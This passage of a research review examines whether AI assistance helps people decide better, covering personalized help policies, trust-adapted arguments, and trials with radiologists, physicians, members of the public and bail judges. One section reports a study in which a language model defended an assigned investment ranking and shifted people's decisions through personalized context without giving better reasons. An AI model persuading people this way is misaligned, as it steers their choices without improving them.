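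The overreliers' gain probably came from hiding the AI's advice when it was wrong. For them, the personalized policy was identical to recommendation first on the 80% of questions where the AI's answer was at least valid, and differed only on the 20% where it was wrong. If the whole six-point gain came from those questions, overreliers scored about 30 points higher on them without the advice than with it.

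### One rule for everyone

A simpler design would hide wrong advice from everybody. No condition in the trial did this, but two of its groups together received exactly that treatment: the overreliers who got their own policy, and the other people who got the overreliers' policy. They scored 3 and 8 points above the AI. The statistical tests imply 226 overreliers and 272 others (they cover only 498 of the 526 people), so a common rule would have averaged:

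(226 × 3 + 272 × 8) / 498 ≈ 5.7 points above the AI

The same weighting gives about 4.1 points for personalizing.

This is a rough recombination of groups, not a result of the trial. Both averages include the same overreliers, so the gap depends on the difference between 8 and 5 points among everyone else. That difference could easily be chance, since the standard error of the gap is about as large as the gap itself. In the probe study of 147 people, which also tried the policies in the second half of its session, the same calculation instead favors personalizing, with about 3.5 points versus 2.0 for the common rule, but with even more uncertainty.

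The evidence for the common rule is stronger on speed. In the larger trial, people would have taken about 36 seconds per question with it and 42 with personalized help, though the smaller study found no such difference. People who were not overreliers also rated the overreliers' policy as significantly more helpful than any other, including the one the researchers designed for them.

If a designer had known all the results in advance and given each group the best of the four policies, overreliers would have scored 3 points above the AI and everyone else 9 points above it. The average would have been 6.3 points above the AI, only about half a point more than under the common rule. The trial is good evidence that hiding wrong advice helps overreliers, but it gives little reason to think that other people need a different rule.

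### What the answer key contributed

Hiding wrong advice from everyone is impossible in practice, because no working system can identify which advice is wrong. Swaroop and colleagues used the answer key to set the AI's "uncertainty", counting the AI as uncertain when its recommendation was wrong and as certain otherwise. They acknowledge that a trained model may not estimate its uncertainty this well. Buçinca and colleagues used the answer key the same way in their reinforcement-learning study.

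With such a signal, a person needs very little skill to beat the AI. Someone in the alien game who copied every recommendation they saw, and never saw a wrong one, would earn 70 points per 100 questions from the copied answers alone, which equals the AI's score. Solving any of the 20 questions with hidden recommendations would put them ahead. If they solved those as well as unassisted people did in the earlier timed experiment (51%), they would score about 80. The overreliers in the trial scored only about 73.

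The exercise task in the reinforcement-learning study had only two options, which makes the advantage even larger. In the study's second test, the AI was right 73.3% of the time. If a policy showed every right recommendation and hid every wrong one, someone who copied the recommendations they saw and guessed at random on the rest would average about 87%. The learned accuracy policies came fairly close to that policy, and people scored 75% to 77% with them. People's narrow lead over the AI is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would achieve complementarity without the answer key.

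Adapting to people's need for cognition seems to have added little to accuracy in that study, since the accuracy policies chose similar help for both groups (p = .10 for the difference). Buçinca and colleagues conclude that these policies worked by making people unlikely to rely on the AI when it was wrong, not by making them think harder. However, the study never gave both groups the same adaptive policy, so it did not test whether separate policies made anyone more accurate.

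A real confidence signal would hide some good advice and let some bad advice through. Return to the person in the alien game who copies whatever they see. Let h be the share of wrong recommendations that the system hides, and f the share of valid ones that it hides by mistake. Hiding a wrong recommendation gains 0.51 points on average, because the person would otherwise score 0. Hiding a valid one loses 0.365, because valid recommendations average 0.875 and the person averages 0.51 alone. Per 100 questions, the change is:

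20 × 0.51h − 80 × 0.365f = 10.2h − 29.2f

A perfect signal, which hides all of the AI's wrong advice and none of its correct advice, adds 10.2 points. One that hides 60% of the wrong advice and 10% of the correct advice adds 3.2. The signal in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks flagged seven of the AI's eight errors but also 18 of its 42 correct answers. A signal like that would hide so much correct advice that the person would lose 3.6 points. A stricter threshold would reduce the loss but also catch fewer errors. These estimates assume that people do as well on the hidden questions as on the rest, which is optimistic if the AI is unsure about questions that people also find hard.

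### Adapting to trust

Some systems, such as those by Noti and Chen and by Ma and colleagues, work without access to the correct answers. But their estimates combine information about the case with information about the person, so they also do not separate the benefit of adapting to the person from the benefit of knowing when the AI is wrong.

*Adjust for Trust*, by Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason, provides the clearest evidence that information about the person can help by itself. It adapts help to how much the user currently trusts the AI. Participants each worked through 30 questions. For each one, they first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and confidence and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

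In the study's first task, people answered school science questions with two options and got 67% right without help. In the second, doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients and got 74% right without help. A simulated AI with calibrated confidence was right on 71% of questions, and an overconfident version, used only for the science questions, was right on 64%. Each science condition had 30 people, and each diagnosis condition had 20 doctors.

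High trust and low trust in the AI were each associated with a different kind of mistake. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The adaptive assistant was designed to counteract these tendencies. If the person's last rating was 4 or lower, it added a short argument for its answer. If the rating was 9 or 10, it added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Compared with no added arguments, the supporting arguments reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% and raised accuracy by 10% to 19% when trust was low. When trust was high, the counterarguments reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%.

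Showing the same arguments on every question worked less well, and always showing supporting arguments made the doctors less accurate. Using both kinds of argument adaptively gave better overall results than using either alone. On the science questions, a ten-second pause before the final answer also reduced overreliance when trust was high. A false message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

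The researchers repeated the science task with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people per condition. The model answered each question ten times. Its most common answer became the recommendation, and its own reasoning supplied the arguments for and against:

| | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers, trust low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected, trust low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
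| Wrong advice followed, trust high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Knowing when the AI was wrong cannot explain the gains in the simulated studies. In those studies, the researchers chose at random whether each AI answer was correct, with a probability based on the AI's confidence in that answer, regardless of what had happened before. A person's trust rating therefore could not help predict whether the next answer would be wrong. The AI's confidence could, but the system ignored it when deciding whether to add an argument.

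It is less certain that trust was the reason the timing worked. No condition added arguments to the same number of questions chosen at random, which might have worked as well. The comparisons also depend on which moments count as low or high trust, and the arguments themselves may have changed people's later ratings. A few very distrustful people could account for many of the low-trust moments. Averaging within each person first gave similar trends, but most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough data.

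These accuracy figures cover only questions on which the person and the AI first disagreed, so they do not directly test either standard. A check in the paper's appendix allows an estimate for the science questions with the calibrated AI. People who received no added arguments accepted 59% of the AI's corrections and kept 65% of their own right answers. Their final answers were right in 61.9% of disagreements. These rates imply that the AI alone was right in about 56% of disagreements and the person alone in about 44%. People almost always keep an answer that the AI shares, so this group apparently achieved complementarity without adaptive help. Being closely matched with the AI and getting feedback on every question may have helped.

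The system also needs to know how much the person trusts the AI, which is hard to infer from behavior alone. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier questions, such as using the AI's recent accuracy. The best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings. None scored above 0.50 at detecting moments of low or high trust, on a scale where 1 means finding every such moment without false alarms. Asking people is easier, and in an appendix check, those who gave ratings behaved much like those who did not. But the participants rated their trust just after learning the correct answer, which many real users learn much later or never.

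### How changing the help changes the person

A policy built from past behavior assumes that people will respond to advice as they did before. But they may rely on it more when it appears less often, a scarcity effect. The earlier alien experiment showed this effect among people without timers and the reverse among people with them.

There is a similar hint in the 2025 trial. Among people who were not overreliers, those whose policy hid wrong advice followed 61% of inferior recommendations, compared with 51% for those with the personalized policy. Scarcity is one possible explanation, but they may also have sensibly learned to trust the advice because what they saw was never wrong. Because the filter was perfect, the extra reliance did little harm and made them faster.

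Hiding some of the AI's advice could lead people to follow more wrong recommendations if the filter is imperfect. Suppose hiding some advice makes a person follow 55% of the wrong recommendations they still see, up from 40%. The filter then has to catch more than 27% of the wrong recommendations to reduce the number the person follows. Showing warnings less often might help, however, because Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine counterarguments less closely when they see them on every question.

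Early help may also shape later habits. In the second half of the session in the 2025 trial, people who were not overreliers followed 18% of wrong recommendations if they still had the random mix and 41% if they had the personalized policy. They followed inferior recommendations at similar rates, 55% and 51%. Swaroop and colleagues infer that people with the random mix had learned to verify the AI's answer. Checking shows whether a medicine is wrong, but not whether a valid one is inferior. With the personalized policy, some people verified the answers, while others ignored the AI or followed it whether it was right or wrong.

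The smaller study offers some support for this account. People in it had the random mix for ten minutes before any policy began, and those who were not overreliers then followed only 22% of wrong recommendations, whichever policy they got. If the account is right, a system that adapts after six minutes removes the variety before people have learned from it.

That analysis was exploratory, and four extra minutes seem a short time to form a lasting habit. The smaller study also classified people by all their answers in the first half, which probably sorted them better than two probes did. In the larger trial, the personalized policy always showed wrong recommendations first, whereas the random mix sometimes made people answer before seeing them. This difference could explain some of the gap between 18% and 41%, even if early experience had no effect.

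### When personalization only persuades

Adapting to the person can also change their decisions without giving them any better reason to change them. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people with stock market experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss their rankings with a language model, and then rank the companies again. The researchers chose companies that investors could reasonably rank in any order, and gave the model one of the six possible rankings to defend, regardless of what the participant thought.

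The study varied two kinds of personalization independently, with 60 people in each of the four combinations. Personalized style matched the model's tone and manner to the person's scores on a personality questionnaire. Personalized context tied the arguments to the person's life, including their job, income, household and values. The evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

With personalized context, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it, and the odds of moving further toward the model's ranking roughly doubled. Style had no significant effect on decisions after correction for multiple tests. People noticed the personalized context and said the model had influenced them more. But they did not rate the model as significantly more correct, intelligent or trustworthy, and they did not become more confident in their rankings than people without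 the context.

The task had no right answer, so the study measured influence, not accuracy. It still shows why acceptance of personalized advice is a poor measure of success. Suppose personalization led someone who cannot tell good advice from bad to follow the AI in 60% of disagreements instead of 35%. In the first section's worked example, their score would rise from 73.5 to 76, but only because the AI is more accurate than the person. If the AI were less accurate than the person, the same change would lower the score.

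The influence may also be strongest on the people least able to resist it. In an exploratory analysis, Rahman and colleagues found that less experienced investors felt more influenced by the model and gained more confidence from the conversation than experienced investors did. But the effect of personalized context did not reliably differ between the two groups.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

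To find out what adapting to the person adds, researchers could randomly assign people to four designs:

| | Same rule for everyone | Rule depends on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores model confidence | Recommendation first on every case | Recommendation after for overreliers, recommendation first for others |
| Uses model confidence | Hide advice below one confidence threshold | Hide advice below a higher threshold for overreliers than for others |

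The most informative comparison is between the two designs that use model confidence. If separate thresholds for different people beat a single threshold for everyone, information about the person helps even when the system already estimates whether the AI is wrong. If they do equally well, the single threshold is better because it needs no personal data. Comparing the single threshold with showing the recommendation first on every case would reveal how much a realistic confidence signal contributes.

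The confidence scores would have to come from the AI, not the answer key. Researchers would also need to choose the thresholds using data from earlier participants, or the single threshold might do worse only because it was set badly. A fifth group could get thresholds meant for other, randomly chosen participants, which would hide about the same total amount of advice without matching the threshold to the person. This is a stronger control than the swapped policies in the 2025 trial, which gave everyone the policy meant for the opposite group. Comparing the results with those of an unassisted group and of the AI working alone would show whether any design meets the lower or the higher standard.

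Every group should start with the same help for the same length of time, since early help may affect later habits. A second session some weeks later would show whether people who had overrelied on the AI still did, and whether a rule based on the first session still suited them.

The experiment would have to be large. The standard errors in the 2025 trial imply that people's scores had a standard deviation of roughly 16 percentage points. With about 125 people per condition, the trial could reliably detect only differences in overall accuracy of about six points or more. Detecting a difference of two points, slightly more than the gap in the recombination above, would take about 1,000 people per design. Having each person try several designs would reduce that number, but using one design could change how they used the next.

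## Whether the findings hold for professionals at work

Most people in the experiments so far were online workers doing an unfamiliar task for an hour or less. Professionals might use AI better because they know the work and often have information the AI lacks, or worse if experience makes them more attached to their own judgment. The best evidence comes from studies of radiologists, physicians, judges and people seeking medical advice. In several of these studies, AI assistance did not meet even the lower standard.

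### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with no added information, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI gave a probability for each of several findings. It was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and never used clinical histories. No definitive test exists for most of these findings, so the researchers compared each answer with the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

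The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists used the AI's predictions when they could see them, and the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their answers did not get significantly closer to the experts' judgment. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. On average, then, the AI's help did not meet the lower standard. It did not meet the higher one either, because the AI alone outperformed most of the radiologists.

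Unfamiliarity or distrust probably does not explain this. The radiologists had studied 50 example cases with the AI's output, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference either.

Gains and losses canceled out in the average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

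### Why more information made some answers worse

Someone who combined the AI's prediction correctly with what they already knew would not do worse, on average, for having seen it. To find out what radiologists did instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how they changed their minds:

log-odds with AI = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds without AI

Someone who combines the two correctly has b = d = 1, if "AI's evidence" covers only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own. This underreliance cannot explain the harm, because a person who moves only part of the way toward the right conclusion will miss some corrections, but the decisions they do change will still be better on average.

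The harm came from a second mistake. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients, and for one patient the radiologist estimates the probability at 40% and the AI at 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, the AI's prediction looks like evidence for the finding, and with the estimated weights the radiologist would raise their estimate to about 50%. But the AI might usually give 60% when an X-ray looks this suspicious to a radiologist, in which case its 30% would be a reason for the radiologist to lower their estimate.

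By the model's estimates, the AI's prediction was misleading in this way in about 23% of assessments, and the radiologists' answers on these did get worse when they saw it. The radiologists relied too little on the AI when it was confident and drew the wrong conclusion from its prediction when it was uncertain, so neither raising nor lowering their overall trust in it would have solved the problem.

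### Which radiologists gained

In the same experiment, 48% of radiologists did better with the AI than without it. That figure is weak evidence of real differences between them, because with an average effect near zero, about half would improve by chance.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences among 140 of the radiologists, using 15 findings. They measured error as the difference between a radiologist's probability and the experts', on a scale from 0 to 100. Without help, individual radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The AI's effect ranged from increasing a radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4 points. Years of experience, specializing in chest radiology and having used AI tools before did not predict who benefited.

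Unassisted skill did not reliably predict how much radiologists gained from AI assistance either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on the same cases, weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more. That pattern was largely due to chance, since the link was no longer significant when they used separate cases.

The AI's accuracy mattered far more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the experts' judgment, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, their error rose by 17 points. So even people who give an AI little weight can be badly misled when it is very wrong. This fits the online trials, where knowing when the AI was wrong seemed to matter more than knowing about the person.

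Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that radiologists' calibration, or how closely their confidence matches their actual accuracy, may be related to how much they gain from AI after all. Martin reanalyzed data from all 227 radiologists, counting how often their yes-or-no judgments matched the experts'. Average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those who were better calibrated gained more, by about 0.5 points per standard deviation. Among those with similar calibration, less accurate radiologists gained more, by about 0.7 points. The more accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated, so the two effects partly canceled out when Martin looked at accuracy alone.

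These differences are large compared with the average gain of half a point. By Martin's estimates, a radiologist who was one standard deviation less accurate and better calibrated than average would gain roughly 1.7 points, and one with the opposite traits would lose about 0.7. But the calibration result was not significant under two other ways of measuring calibration, or in a subset of 140 radiologists meant to match Yu and colleagues' sample.

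### AI in a working hospital

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The study covers more than 100,000 scans. Radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it reported an embolism and 97% of the time when it reported none.

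The radiologists varied widely in how much they relied on the AI. Some rejected half of the embolisms it reported, while others accepted nearly all. Across the group, the rejection rate fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

The agreement rates do not show whether either group was right. Radiologists may have learned that the AI was reliable, or may have stopped checking its output. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while reading speed stayed stable and patient mortality did not change. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret this as better workflow without worse outcomes. But mortality is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy, because many missed or false diagnoses do not affect whether a patient survives.

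Results from other kinds of imaging are also modest. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of AI for three-dimensional breast imaging, found no significant improvement for junior or senior radiologists. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, a small study, radiologists included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75.4% of readings without AI and 78.3% with it, not a significant difference. The least experienced radiologists gained the most. The Swedish mammography trial had a better result, but its AI also determined how many radiologists read each image.

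### Physicians with a language model

Unlike a list of probabilities, a chatbot lets a physician ask questions. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether this helps. They gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases, and randomly assigned them to use either the usual references and search engines alone or these plus GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

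Physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing whether the physician had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% interval -4 to 8). The trial therefore found no clear gain from giving physicians GPT-4, though it could not rule out a moderate one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, well above that of the physicians who used it.

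The gap between 76% and 92% may exaggerate how much good advice physicians turned down. The researchers refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds and gave it the complete case, while physicians wrote their own questions. Complete written answers also earn higher scores, and a hurried physician may leave out details that a language model easily includes. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer, but this difference was not statistically significant either (0.7 to 2.8).

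The physicians' gains did not clearly depend on their level of training or how often they used the chatbot. The estimated gain was 3 points for residents, who are still in training, and 0.5 points for senior physicians. It was 5 points for those who used the chatbot more than once a month and -0.5 points for the rest. Each group had so few physicians that these differences could easily be due to chance.

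The cause is uncertain too. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists the explanations that Goh and colleagues proposed, none of which the trial tested: physicians may have written poor prompts, held on to their first impression, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Poor prompts would be poor communication, and the other two would be underreliance.

*From Tool to Teammate* later followed up the first explanation with another randomized trial. In this trial, GPT-4 was given instructions designed to support joint reasoning with clinicians, so that success would depend less on a physician's skill at prompting.

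The task may also matter. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage five patients. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with conventional resources, which meets the lower standard. Such questions often have no single right answer, so a physician can add a good suggestion from the model without abandoning their own. That would make these questions more like the creation tasks on which Vaccaro and colleagues found better results.

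All three trials used versions of GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models. Microsoft's 2026 study evaluated a much stronger system but did not test physicians working with it.

### Members of the public

People without medical training have more to gain from a model's knowledge, but they may not know what to tell it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in medical situations that doctors had written, such as being a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

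The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Given the full description, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and significantly worse at naming conditions, with the odds of naming a relevant one 1.76 times higher in the control group.

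The help therefore failed both standards, though the control group set a tougher baseline than people with no help at all. The records of the conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost:

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

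The first loss came from people leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the person's first message omitted something important. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of these. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

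The second loss came after the model had given a useful answer. Relevant conditions came up in about two thirds of the conversations, but only about a third of people's final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had chosen among the suggestions at random. This was partly underreliance, since people left out good suggestions, but they could not easily tell which ones were good.

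Participants were acting out a description, while real patients can feel their own symptoms and may describe them better. The models are also old, but better medical knowledge alone would not fix these failures, because the models already had most of the knowledge they needed. Tests without real people could have missed these failures. When the researchers replaced the participants with users simulated by a language model, the results were better and only weakly related to those of real people.

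### Judges with a risk score

In courts, the algorithm may be worse than the judge it advises. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The algorithm, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate their risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. A formula then turns these risk scores into a recommendation. The trial gave the judge this recommendation in randomly selected cases.

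Researchers cannot simply count the judge's mistakes. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. But random assignment makes it possible to calculate the difference in mistakes between the two groups. Suppose the judge grants signature bonds to 75 of 100 people without the recommendation, and 60 of them return to court. With it, the judge grants them to 70 of another 100 similar people, and 58 return. Let N be the unknown number in each hundred who would return if released this way:

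- Without the recommendation, the judge makes 15 + (N − 60) mistakes.
- With it, the judge makes 12 + (N − 58) mistakes.

The second total is one lower than the first, whatever N is.

In the real data on 1,891 cases, the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate, so it did not meet the lower standard. The algorithm alone made significantly more mistakes than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have caused trouble. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

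The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 76% when the judge had. Yet the share of people who had to post cash bail stayed at about 25%, so the judge became harsher in some cases and more lenient in others. Neither overreliance nor underreliance clearly explains why the decisions did not improve. Judges are usually right to disregard a recommendation that is worse than their own judgment.

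In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, human-AI teams usually did best when the person was better at the task than the AI. The bail trial shows that this advantage alone does not guarantee that the team will do well.

The wider evidence on courts is similar. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in research on how judges differ in their responses to these tools. *Triage Score* (2026) applies the same comparison of judge alone, algorithm alone and both together to a newer randomized trial in Utah.

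### What adapting the help could add

None of these trials adapted the help to the professional using it. The radiology results suggest adapting it to the case, since the AI's predictions helped on some X-rays and did harm on others. Agarwal and colleagues calculated from their data how best to divide the cases. If missing a finding is serious enough, the AI alone should decide roughly half of the cases, and radiologists should decide most of the rest without seeing its predictions. Compared with radiologists working alone, this would reduce serious errors and cut the cost of radiologists' time by nearly half. These results come from a calculation for one finding at a time, not from a trial, and they depend on radiologists reading the remaining cases as well as before.

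Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, did test such a policy, though with online participants instead of professionals. People judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each one was. The researchers used a first experiment with 1,501 people to choose five designs, then tried them on new people:

| Design | Accuracy |
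|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals, like a traffic light | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored about 73.3%. Showing people its estimate on every statement met the lower standard but not the higher one, while both designs that divided the statements between people and the AI achieved complementarity. Once the AI had taken the statements it was confident about, showing people its estimates on the others made no significant difference. The researchers calculate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best design would barely beat the AI alone.

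They also estimated that using separate rules for different people would have raised accuracy very little, even though people's accuracy with the AI varied predictably with how well they understood the instructions, how hard they worked and how they did on the first few statements. The gain would be small because adjusting the threshold mainly changes who decides the borderline statements, on which the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right. This reasoning would not hold if people differed so much that some needed a completely different rule.

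Two of the studies already described tested adaptive help with professionals. Srinivasan and Thomason studied an assistant that responded to doctors' trust, and the Swedish mammography trial adapted its help only to the case. Neither study compared a rule tailored to each person with an equally good rule for everyone.

Yu and colleagues recommend individualized help for radiologists, though they did not test it. They found no trait that reliably predicted who would gain, so they suggest measuring each radiologist's response to the AI on a realistic set of cases before deciding whether to provide it. This would take many cases, because in Martin's data the change in accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9.4 points from one reading to the next. If a radiologist read 60 cases both with and without the AI, the estimate of their gain would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, more than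 twice the average gain. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 350 cases. Each case would also need a reliable answer, which took five specialists in the radiology experiment.
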